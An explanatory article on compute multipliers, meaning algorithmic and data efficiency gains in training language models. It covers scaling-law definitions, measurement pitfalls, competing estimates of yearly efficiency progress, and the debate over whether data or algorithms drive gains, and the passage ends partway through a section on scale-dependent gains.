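# Compute multipliers: what algorithmic efficiency gains are worth to frontier AI labs

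## What a compute multiplier is

A compute multiplier is an improvement in training methods that gives an AI developer the same result as more computing power would. A company that changes part of its training code and then matches last year's performance with half the computation has found a multiplier of 2. Multipliers matter most to the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs spend billions of dollars on computing power, so even a modest improvement can save a great deal of money. People disagree about how much multipliers are worth. Some think a few lines of code can be worth $100 million or more to a lab, while others think computing power decides who leads and secret methods add little.

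### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, or has it attempt problems and reinforces the attempts that succeed. Pre-training made up 90–99% of all training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Post-training and generating synthetic data now also take large amounts of compute.

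Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It is roughly 6NT, where N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Frontier models need far more. According to company statements relayed on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), most of Anthropic's frontier models took up to 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. Such counts normally cover only the final training run, which produces the released model, and leave out earlier experiments. The difference can be large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, although its development as a whole probably took more compute.

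Developers judge pre-training by the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The lower the probability it assigned to the tokens that actually came next, the higher the loss. As training compute grows, loss falls in a regular way that researchers call a scaling law, and the usual formula is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−γ)

where C is compute, and A and γ are constants that researchers fit to the results of many runs. E is a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of compute removes that part. The best-known constants come from the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper by Hoffmann and colleagues. In the form in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, restate them, E is 1.69 and γ works out at about 0.15. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then ends at a loss of about 1.91, and a run with twice the compute at about 1.89.

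So doubling the spending produces a drop of 0.02, which looks negligible. The effect on useful tasks is easier to see. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a stylised example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He thinks another tenfold increase may be the difference between the skill of an undergraduate and that of a PhD.

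### The ratio and its two uses

Let C_old(L) be the compute that the old method needs to reach performance L, and C_new(L) the compute that the new method needs. The compute multiplier is

m = C_old(L) / C_new(L)

L is usually a loss, but it can also be a benchmark score that improves steadily with compute. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) use this ratio in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They fit a scaling law to each method, then solve both laws for the compute needed to reach the same loss.

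In Amodei's example, a lab with m = 2 can build the 40% model for $5 million instead of $10 million, or keep spending $10 million and get a model that would previously have cost $20 million. Every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so a doubling adds 20 × log₁₀ 2, or about 6 points, and raises the score from 40% to about 46%. Amodei reports that labs typically choose the second option, and even raise their spending, because a more capable model is worth so much to them.

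The second use leads to the idea of effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as the efficiency gain times the training compute, m × C. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with a method three times as efficient as that of 2023 has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, measured against 2023. The reference year is essential because effective compute has no natural baseline, and two labs that use different reference methods can't compare their figures.

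Another mistake is to read a percentage gain in efficiency as the percentage of compute saved. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of up to 40% for its optimizer, the part of the training code that decides how to adjust the weights after each batch of text. A 40% gain means m = 1.4, so a lab needs 1/1.4 of its former compute, a saving of 29%.

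### Small, medium and very large

Amodei writes that every frontier lab regularly finds multipliers, frequently small ones (about 1.2x), sometimes medium ones (about 2x), and once in a while very large ones (about 10x). If the gains multiplied, four small ones would slightly exceed one medium one (1.2⁴ is about 2.07), and about thirteen would equal a very large one.

Two papers from 2026 illustrate the lower two classes. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* presents a design that changes how information passes between the layers of a model. Averaged over four model sizes, a standard design needs 1.58 times as much compute to reach the same loss, a multiplier of 1.58. Two competing designs have multipliers of 1.35 and 1.30. At the largest size, the new design's loss is only 2.7% lower than the standard design's. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*,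 a new optimizer, MuonMD, has a multiplier of 2.01 over the standard one, AdamW.

Single discoveries worth 10x are much harder to point to. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta wrote that it could reach the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. That figure combines nine months of changes to architecture, optimization and data. It is also relative to Meta's own earlier work, and a weaker starting point produces a larger multiplier.

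*Compute Multipliers*, a 2023 essay by the machine-learning researcher James Betker, had already defined the term more strictly than Amodei, as a discovery that improves efficiency "across all model scales". Betker writes that a 20% gain is like suddenly having 20% more GPUs, the chips that do the training. In practice the gain is slightly better than that, because chips in a large cluster lose time waiting for one another, and a cluster that is 20% larger may run only 18% faster.

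Betker's condition has a precise meaning in terms of scaling laws. Suppose the old and the new method share the same floor E and the same exponent γ, and differ only in the constant A. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

m = (A_old / A_new)^(1/γ)

The loss L no longer appears in the formula, so the multiplier is the same for small and large models. The formula also shows why small differences in loss matter so much. With γ at about 0.15, a method that makes A 10% smaller has a multiplier of about 2. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) derives the same kind of result for a new architecture and checks it. The fitted exponents of the old and new designs agree to three digits, and the measured multiplier stays between 1.13 and 1.29 across four model sizes, with no trend.

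If the exponents differ, m changes with the size of the run, so a single number applies only to the size at which it was measured. Most researchers still call such gains compute multipliers. Betker's definition is narrower, but it describes the property a lab wants before it risks a large run on a new idea.

### How a lab tests a candidate

Training a frontier model twice to test one idea is too expensive, so a lab trains a series of small models of increasing size, once with the change and once without. It fits a curve to each series and compares how much compute is needed with and without the change to reach the same performance. Meta describes using this procedure for Muse Spark, fitting a scaling law to a series of small models and comparing the FLOP needed for a given level of performance.

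Ferbach and colleagues ran such a test by training models from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters with several optimizers, using 20 tokens of text per parameter. An optimizer's most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The best learning rate changes with model size, and searching for it at the largest sizes would have taken too much compute. So they searched at the smaller sizes, fitted a rule to the best values and used that rule for the larger models. The whole project used as much compute as one H100 chip, a standard Nvidia data-centre GPU, provides in about 22 years.

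The paper's own optimizer, ADANA, kept or increased its advantage over AdamW as models grew. Muon and AdEMAMix also beat AdamW, but their advantage shrank with model size, so testing only small models would have overstated their value at larger sizes.

Uneven tuning can also distort a multiplier. A carefully tuned new method will look better than an untuned old one, and the multiplier will then measure the researchers' effort. Chen and colleagues guard against this by working out a separate training recipe for every architecture they compare. To test their forecast, they also trained a model of 7.4 billion parameters with eight times the compute of any run used in the fit, and its loss matched the predicted curve.

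Even careful tests of the same method disagree. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* reports a multiplier of 1.55 for Muon against AdamW at one fixed loss, with a confidence interval from 1.49 to 1.63. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found a 40% gain across scales, while Ferbach and colleagues found a gain that shrinks. The narrow confidence interval reflects only the scatter of the points around the curve, not how the result would change with another dataset, model size or way of tuning AdamW. A multiplier applies only to the comparison that produced it, so a lab that reads about a 1.5x gain still has to find out what the change does in its own training code.

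Betker concludes that, since anyone with enough compute can set a benchmark record, the only way to show that a new idea is better is to compare it with other ideas using the same amount of compute. He thinks most published ideas would fail this test.

### Why multipliers do not simply multiply

If one change gives 2x and another gives 3x, the two together give 6x if they are independent, meaning that the second helps as much after the first as before it. Often it helps less, because both changes may fix the same problem, such as instability during training.

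Gundlach and colleagues measured how much multiplying separate gains overstates the combined gain. They took a small modern transformer (the type of model that nearly all labs use) and undid one improvement at a time to see how much more compute it then needed. The modern version differs from an early transformer in four ways: its activation function, its normalization, how it encodes word positions and its learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate results predicts a combined gain of 3.55x, but when they undid all four improvements at once, the gain was only 1.33x. For the larger set of changes since the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer, the product was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x.

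They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Ford Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because nothing around it fits, so the swap would make the modern engine look better than it is. Undoing one improvement in a modern model overstates its value in the same way, because developers chose the other parts to work with it.

These models had only a few million parameters, and the exact figures depend on how they are estimated. Using individual training curves instead of fitted scaling laws, Gundlach and colleagues get 2.7x rather than 1.33x, and 5.9x rather than 7.9x. Both are still well below the products of the separate results. A lab that estimates its yearly progress by multiplying the results of separate tests will probably overstate it. Testing the whole new recipe against the whole old one, as Meta did, gives a safer figure.

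### What counts as compute, and what counts as a better method

Several other kinds of progress make AI cheaper or better. Whether they count as compute multipliers depends on the unit used to measure compute and on what the comparison holds fixed.

Faster code is the most common source of confusion. Suppose a chip can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second but achieves only 400 trillion in practice, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. If engineers rewrite the code and raise this to 500 trillion, the training run takes 20% less time and money, a multiplier of 1.25 in dollars. The number of operations hasn't changed, so the multiplier in FLOP is exactly 1. Amodei counts such gains, and includes running the same model more efficiently on the hardware among his examples of what shifts the curve. Studies that count FLOP, such as *Algorithmic progress in language models*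 (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), exclude them. FlashAttention is hard to classify. It speeds up one of the transformer's central calculations by reducing traffic to and from the chip's memory, yet *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) includes it among three changes that together gave a gain of about 3.5x on a model of 165 million parameters.

Better chips have the same effect on the bill, and Amodei mentions them in the same passage. A chip that does twice as many operations per dollar halves the price of a given model. But the training method is no better, and any rival who can buy the chip gets the same benefit. Low-precision arithmetic is hard to classify because the gain depends on both the chip and the lab's know-how. Newer chips work much faster on numbers with fewer digits, but training with such numbers can fail unless the lab knows which steps tolerate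 them. Josephson lists mixed-precision training, which combines rough and exact numbers, among the improvements that let the Chinese company DeepSeek train its V3 model with relatively little compute.

Betker counts better data as a compute multiplier if an otherwise identical model, trained on it for the same time, reaches a lower loss on a test that the lab cares about. The multiplier therefore depends on the test, since data rich in mathematics will show a large multiplier on mathematics and perhaps none on poetry. Gundlach and colleagues leave data out of their totals because they consider the existing estimates, of up to 3x, too uncertain.

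Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another and usually stronger model, also fits the definition poorly. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the older language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. A multiplier of more than 30 is a fair figure for someone who already has the stronger model or can use somebody else's. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and the two together took 103% of the original compute, so a lab that has to train the stronger model first, and has no other use for it, saves no compute.

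Inference, the running of a finished model for its users, is a separate expense from training. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Josephson puts its training gain at 1x, or no gain, but developers of large models have widely adopted it to save memory. Training and inference costs often fall together, because a better training method lets a lab reach the same quality with a smaller model, which is cheaper to run. Amodei's example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about a tenth as much.

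Post-training fits the definition least well. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to include it with a measure they called the compute-equivalent gain. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, add the enhancement, and measure again. They then estimate C′, the compute the plain model would have needed to reach the improved score. The gain is C′/C, the same ratio as m. Later papers on pre-training, including those of Gundlach and Josephson, have adopted the name.

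Post-training can produce large gains by this measure. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. The extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original run. Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5 and typically added less than 1% to the training compute, though some made the model need far more compute to run.

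Davidson and colleagues worked from published scores and ran no experiments themselves. The scores often gave them only a lower limit on the gain, and they offer the measure as a rough guide. A bigger problem is that the gain depends on the task. InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 on following instructions, above 130 on some other language benchmarks and none on many more. More pre-training compute improves almost every skill a little, but a post-training technique may improve one skill enormously and others not at all, in which case no single value of m describes it.

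## How fast training efficiency has risen, and why

Outsiders cannot see most of the multipliers that labs find, so they estimate a yearly rate of progress by comparing released models of different ages. At 3x a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take a third of that next year and a ninth the year after. Published central estimates range from about 1.6x to about 60x a year. Some of that spread is error, and the rest arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" for different things they measure.

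### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simpler method fixes a score and tracks the least training compute needed to reach it. A researcher picks out each model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, plots training compute against release date and draws a line through the points. If the minimum was C₁ FLOP at the start and C₂ FLOP t years later, efficiency rose by a factor of (C₁/C₂)^(1/t) per year.

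OpenAI applied this method to image recognition in 2020. It measured the training compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model that correctly named the object in a photograph within five guesses 79.1% of the time. By May 2019, EfficientNet could do this with 44 times less compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. Progress was faster on other tasks. The compute needed fell 61-fold in three years for English-to-French translation and fivefold in three months for the video game Dota 2. OpenAI had only a few data points for each task and declined to extrapolate from them. It also noted that the method misses the first arrival of a new ability, when better algorithms may reduce the compute needed from an infeasible amount to a large but feasible one.

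The other method fits a single equation to many AI models at once, with their size, data and release date as inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, introduced it for image recognition and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, or about 2.5x a year. Ho and colleagues then carried it over to language models. They began with a version of the Chinchilla scaling law that has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

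L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

They then assumed that better methods make every parameter and token count for more each year, so that a model from year Y behaves as if it had N · e^(g(Y − Y₀)) parameters and D · e^(h(Y − Y₀)) tokens, where Y₀ is a reference year and g and h are growth rates estimated from the data. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

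Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 variants of this equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on standard bodies of text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 2.8x a year. The confidence interval was 5 to 14 months in an earlier version of the paper but 2 to 22 months in the conference version, equivalent to a gain of between 64x and 1.5x a year.

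Extended from 2014 to 2023, the central estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000x (later papers usually date it from 2012). Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it still contributed more than methods did. The 22,000x figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000x. It is also extremely sensitive to the halving time. It uses 7.5 months, the median of all the variants, but the variant that Ho and colleagues prefer has a halving time of 6.1 months, which would give more than 200,000x over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues have since run experiments and attributed most of the gain to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

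Fitting an equation averages over all the scores, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one. But Ho (2024) points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that this method needs a lot of good data, which is scarce, and assumes a form of scaling law that is probably not exactly right.

### The newer estimates

Benchmarks now become too easy within a year or two, so few cover a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so the method can compare models that have never been run on the same test. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

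They then relate capability to training compute F:

capability = k · ln F + b

Here k is the return on compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from families of models that a developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with twelve models between them. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x, a year.

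The estimated rate depends heavily on k, even when the data are much the same. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives 4x a year, and from the Llama 3.1 family, 20x. Ho and colleagues got 2.7x when they estimated k from all models together. A simple regression of capability on compute and date gave 20x.

Fitting trends to recent models gives even higher rates. The highest central estimates come from an analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025, which is included in Epoch AI's survey of such estimates. The analyst tracked the models that reached each of about a dozen levels on a composite benchmark index with the least training compute. The median gain across levels was 16x a year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with more data was nearly 60x. The analyst's overall guess is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

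Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) is at the other end of the range. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The data and approximate model size stay the same, and contestants document every record, so Gundlach could estimate how many FLOP each one took. He estimates that efficiency rose 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 30x in total. Adding his rough estimate of the gains from better data, and better use of it, raises the total to about 300x, or 2.2x a year.

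Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that training efficiency was rising about 4x a year. He started from the 1.68x his team had published in 2020 and thought progress had sped up since. His number, like his multipliers, includes more efficient use of hardware. Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 paper and the Rosetta Stone paper, wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that his best guess was 10x a year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his number might change from one day to the next. One of his checks compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but the newer one does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the difference corresponds to a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

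| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | Cheapest image models with AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image models, fitted equation | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability scale, models from 2023 on | 6x | 1x to 50x |
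| Catch-up analysis in Epoch AI's survey, 2025 | Cheapest models at fixed index scores, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x |
| Gundlach, 2026 | Small-model speedrun with fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6x | none given |
| Amodei, 2025 | Judgement, includes hardware use | 4x | none given |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement, includes post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

Documents that cite this literature pick very different numbers from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, from a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives 3x to 60x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still took its baseline partly from the older halving times of eight months (2024) and nine months (2022).

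### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers can include a model in these studies only if they know its release date, score and training compute. Developers often keep the compute secret, so many trend lines are fitted to only a handful of models. In a cross-check with the fixed-score method, Ho and colleagues sorted models into narrow bands of capability and measured the gain within each. They found a gain of 3x a year in the band from 0.9 to 1.2 and 400x a year in the band from 1.2 to 1.5. Progress can hardly be a hundred times faster at a slightly higher level of capability, so most of that difference must be noise.

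A single inefficiently trained model can distort a trend line for the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 with a very large amount of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same range and probably took far less. A line that begins at Grok 3 therefore drops steeply, though nobody discovered a huge improvement in that week. In an even more extreme case, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute, which taken literally is a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times, a year. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model that critics consider inefficient, lowers the figure of nearly 60x to 44x and leaves the median at 16x, so outliers explain only part of the high estimates.

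Post-training is also hard to measure. The 2024 study deliberately excluded it. Later studies capture some of its effect because it raises the benchmark scores they use, but too little is public about how much compute it uses to work out a trend. The only yearly rate that Epoch AI's survey lists for post-training is an informal figure of 3x from Anthropic, given without any reasoning. The survey also cites a gain of roughly 10x on science and mathematics tests from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A large one-off gain like that raises the measured rate for the years around it but gives little indication of the rate in later years.

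Developers also tune models to well-known benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which at least one leading lab had published results with benchmarks on which none had. Models' measured capability was only 0.12 units higher on the published group, about a sixth of a year's progress by the paper's estimate, and the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out a small effect or tuning that helps on both groups, but it makes tuning an unlikely explanation for a gap between 3x and 16x.

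The most damaging objection to the fitted equations comes from Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The 2024 study treats the quality of methods as a function of the date alone, as if every lab had the same methods in the same year. But labs' methods differ, and labs choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If labs with poor methods compensate with larger datasets, large datasets will look less useful than they are. The equation will then attribute improvements that came from more data to the passage of time, and the estimated rate of progress will be too high. The estimate will be too low if the labs with the best methods also have the most data.

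Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. A moderate correlation in one direction raised the estimate to 93%, and the same correlation in the other direction lowered it to 16.5%. To judge which case applies, he compared values of β, the exponent for how fast loss falls as data grows. It was about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods stay fixed, and about 0.04 in the 2024 study. Estimating the rate of progress involves dividing by β, so a value nine times too small makes progress look about nine times too fast. If the whole exponential growth rate were nine times lower, 2.8x a year would become about 1.12x. Whitfill presents this as a first pass, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

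To fix this, Whitfill proposes running experiments, in which the researcher rather than the lab decides how much compute each method gets. The speedrun comes close to that. Its rate of 1.6x a year suggests the 2024 figure is too high, though by much less than a factor of nine. But the speedrun covers only small models, so it would miss any method that helps only in large runs.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

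Much of the disagreement comes from conflating two quantities. Catch-up progress is the reduction in compute needed to match a capability level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is how much more capable a model the leading lab can train with a given amount of compute because its methods have improved.

A trend line through the models that reach a fixed score with the least compute necessarily measures catch-up. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with training runs that nobody carried out. A direct measurement would mean training a model with ten times GPT-4's compute but only the methods of GPT-4's time, then comparing it with what the leading labs actually built. The Llama-based estimate attempts this comparison indirectly, using one training recipe to estimate what more compute alone would have achieved.

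Catch-up should be faster because a follower knows that the target is reachable, can read whatever the leader has published and can train on the outputs of stronger models. If the first model to reach a given level used more compute than it needed, avoiding that waste also counts towards the follower's efficiency gain. The leading lab has none of these advantages when it tries to build a model better than any that exists.

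*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000x over the period it covers, while improvements shared by the whole industry raised efficiency by only 7.5x. Training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, and the paper attributes most of the frontier's advance to that growth.

Rates of 16x or 60x a year describe how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls for everybody else, so they are a poor starting point for estimating what a multiplier is worth to a leading lab. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the same distinction between catching up and getting ahead. It lists three ways a lab with less compute can become more efficient: developing better methods and data faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' innovations, or training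 on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only the first gives such a lab a chance of getting ahead.

### Better data or better algorithms?

If training efficiency rose 10x a year, it would have improved about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Anson Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' algorithms do not look that different. He suggests that some gains grow with scale, and that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better data.

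Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the fullest case for this. His main example is Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3. By his account, its architecture and training setup are practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure web content that nobody tests for, such as forum posts from 2008.

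Millidge also points to the labs' spending. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he can tell, from the big labs. These companies pay doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers. Labs also buy working copies of websites and computer systems for models to practise tasks in. Millidge relies mainly on experience in the field and says he offers no detailed evidence. He names some algorithmic changes that mattered, above all the switch to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and thinks such changes have begun to contribute more.

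Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, breaks the gains down further, into five kinds:

- **The core learning algorithm.** The transformer was a very large improvement. Changes since 2018 add up to less than 10x, or about 30% a year.
- **Longer inputs.** New designs let a model handle long texts without running out of memory. Byrnes thinks they matter a great deal but cannot put a number on them.
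- **Tuning for particular hardware.** This might be worth 20x over a careless first version. It has a ceiling, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time.
- **Data.** Examples are expert-written material, synthetic data and better filtering.
- **New kinds of training and use.** Byrnes puts reasoning and the ability to process images here, and considers a single efficiency figure for them meaningless.

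Byrnes tests this breakdown on GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train in 2019. A 2026 program called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. He guesses, without having checked in detail, that cheaper hardware accounts for 6x, the core algorithm for 5x, hardware tuning for 2.5x and better data for 8x, which multiply to 600. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100x in seven years, or 1.9x a year.

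Byrnes is sceptical of Amodei's 4x a year for the same reason. Seven years at that rate would come to about 16,000x, and he cannot find improvements to match. Amodei offered 4x as the current rate and gave a much lower one for 2020, which weakens the objection, but Byrnes replies that even a rate that rose over time would imply at least 3,000x. He suspects that Amodei is double counting. If a lab buys more chips, loses efficiency because they are harder to connect, and then restores it with better code, Amodei may count the recovery as a multiplier even though the lab is only as efficient as it was before.

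Millidge had proposed testing directly where the gain comes from by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han did this in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public body of text, then trained small models using the combinations. They compared the models by their average result on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since loss is not comparable between models trained on different texts.

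At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest size tested, switching from 2019 to 2025 data raised training efficiency 12.0x (1.51x a year), and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe raised it 3.7x (1.24x a year). Changing both raised it 1.57x a year, or only about 15x over the six years, compared with 44x if the separate gains had multiplied. On these figures, the newer recipe added little for someone who already had the newer data. But the same study also found that data and recipe have largely independent effects on benchmark scores, which fits poorly with this result, so the split between the two is less certain than it appears from these figures.

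Patel and Han doubt that their result carries over to frontier models. Small models have little capacity and benefit a lot from careful filtering, while a large model can train on poor text without much harm and may suffer if filtering leaves too little text to train on. Their runs also use a ten-millionth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. Many changes to model design exist to keep training stable at that scale, and experiments on small models don't measure that benefit.

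Gundlach draws the opposite conclusion from similar facts and thinks that the quality of the text itself was worth only 2x to 4x. When the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 with modern data, the largest version needed less than a third of the original's training tokens, and the smallest about a tenth. But OpenAI had a small dataset and passed through it perhaps ten times, while Karpathy used fresh text throughout and balanced model size and data better. OpenAI could have had much of the gain by collecting more text of the same quality and using it well.

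The two sides are partly answering different questions. The 2024 estimate is based on how well models predict fixed bodies of ordinary text, which training on mathematics problems does little to improve. Patel and Han measure benchmark scores, which depend heavily on whether the training data resembles the test. Gundlach accepts that data may explain most of the progress on specialised benchmarks. Customers pay for performance on tasks, so benchmarks are closer to what matters commercially, and the case for data is strong on benchmarks. This doesn't show that algorithms were unimportant, because no one has run the experiment at the scale where they should matter most.

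### What a rival can copy

An employee who understands an algorithmic insight can reproduce the gain at another company. But nobody can memorise a dataset of expert answers that took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to assemble, so a rival would have to copy the files or pay for the work to be redone. If most progress comes from better data, one might therefore expect a lab to lose little when a researcher leaves.

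But much of what counts as data progress is know-how. The datasets that Patel and Han compared are mostly selections from the same public crawl of the web. The newer ones are better because their makers learned how to filter it, for instance by training a small model to predict which pages improve performance. Someone who knows how to build the filter can apply it to the same public pages. Gundlach's point about how often to repeat a text and how large a model to train on it also concerns know-how. Most of the 12.0x therefore comes from knowledge that an engineer could take to another job, unlike the material that labs buy from experts.

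On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Patel argued that rivals can extract much of the value of a lab's data by training on the answers its public models give, but cannot recover its training tricks that way. He takes the speed at which open models catch up as evidence that data drives most progress. That inference is weak, because rivals would also catch up quickly if training methods spread through papers and job changes. But his distinction between data and tricks is sound. Anyone who can query a model can get some of the value of the expert dataset it was trained on, while training tricks are hard to infer from its answers. Employees who leave take the tricks with them, but the dataset stays at the lab.

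## Gains that grow with the size of the training run

The transformer is probably the most valuable algorithmic improvement, and its advantage over the design it replaced grew with the amount of compute. It was therefore worth far more to a lab that could afford large runs, and small tests understated its value. Many other improvements give roughly the same multiplier in small and large runs, and estimates of yearly progress usually treat every improvement this way.

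### How a multiplier can grow

The multiplier between two methods is constant only if their scaling laws have the same exponent γ. If they share the floor E but not the exponent, they reach the same loss when

A_old · C_old^(−γ_old) = A_new · C_new^(−γ_new)

Solving for C_old and dividing by C_new gives

m = (A_old / A_new)^(1/γ_old) · C_new^(γ_new/γ_old − 1)

If the new method has the steeper exponent, m rises with every increase in compute. Take an exponent ratio of 1.2, so that m grows as C^0.2. Ten thousand times more compute then makes m about 6.3 times larger. (C here is the compute of the run that uses the new method. Plotted against the old method's compute, m grows more slowly, as C^0.17.)

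Suppose a change with this exponent ratio has m = 0.8 at 10²⁰ FLOP, so it makes training worse at that scale. It breaks even at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and m reaches 8 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab that tested the change only at 10²⁰ FLOP would reject it.

### The transformer and the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues began studying gains that grow with scale after they failed to find the individual improvements behind the estimated 22,000-fold gain. Most of the changes they undid in their small models were worth little. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the model in a manageable range, and doing it before each layer instead of after improved efficiency by 87%. A simpler form of normalization added 9%, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. The AdamW optimizer was 1.67 times as efficient as plain gradient descent.

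They had measured a 7.9x gain for the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer. For what they couldn't test, they took rough figures from other papers: 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, 3x for better datasets, and 1.6x for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Together, these gains multiply to about 76x, which is nearly 300 times too small.

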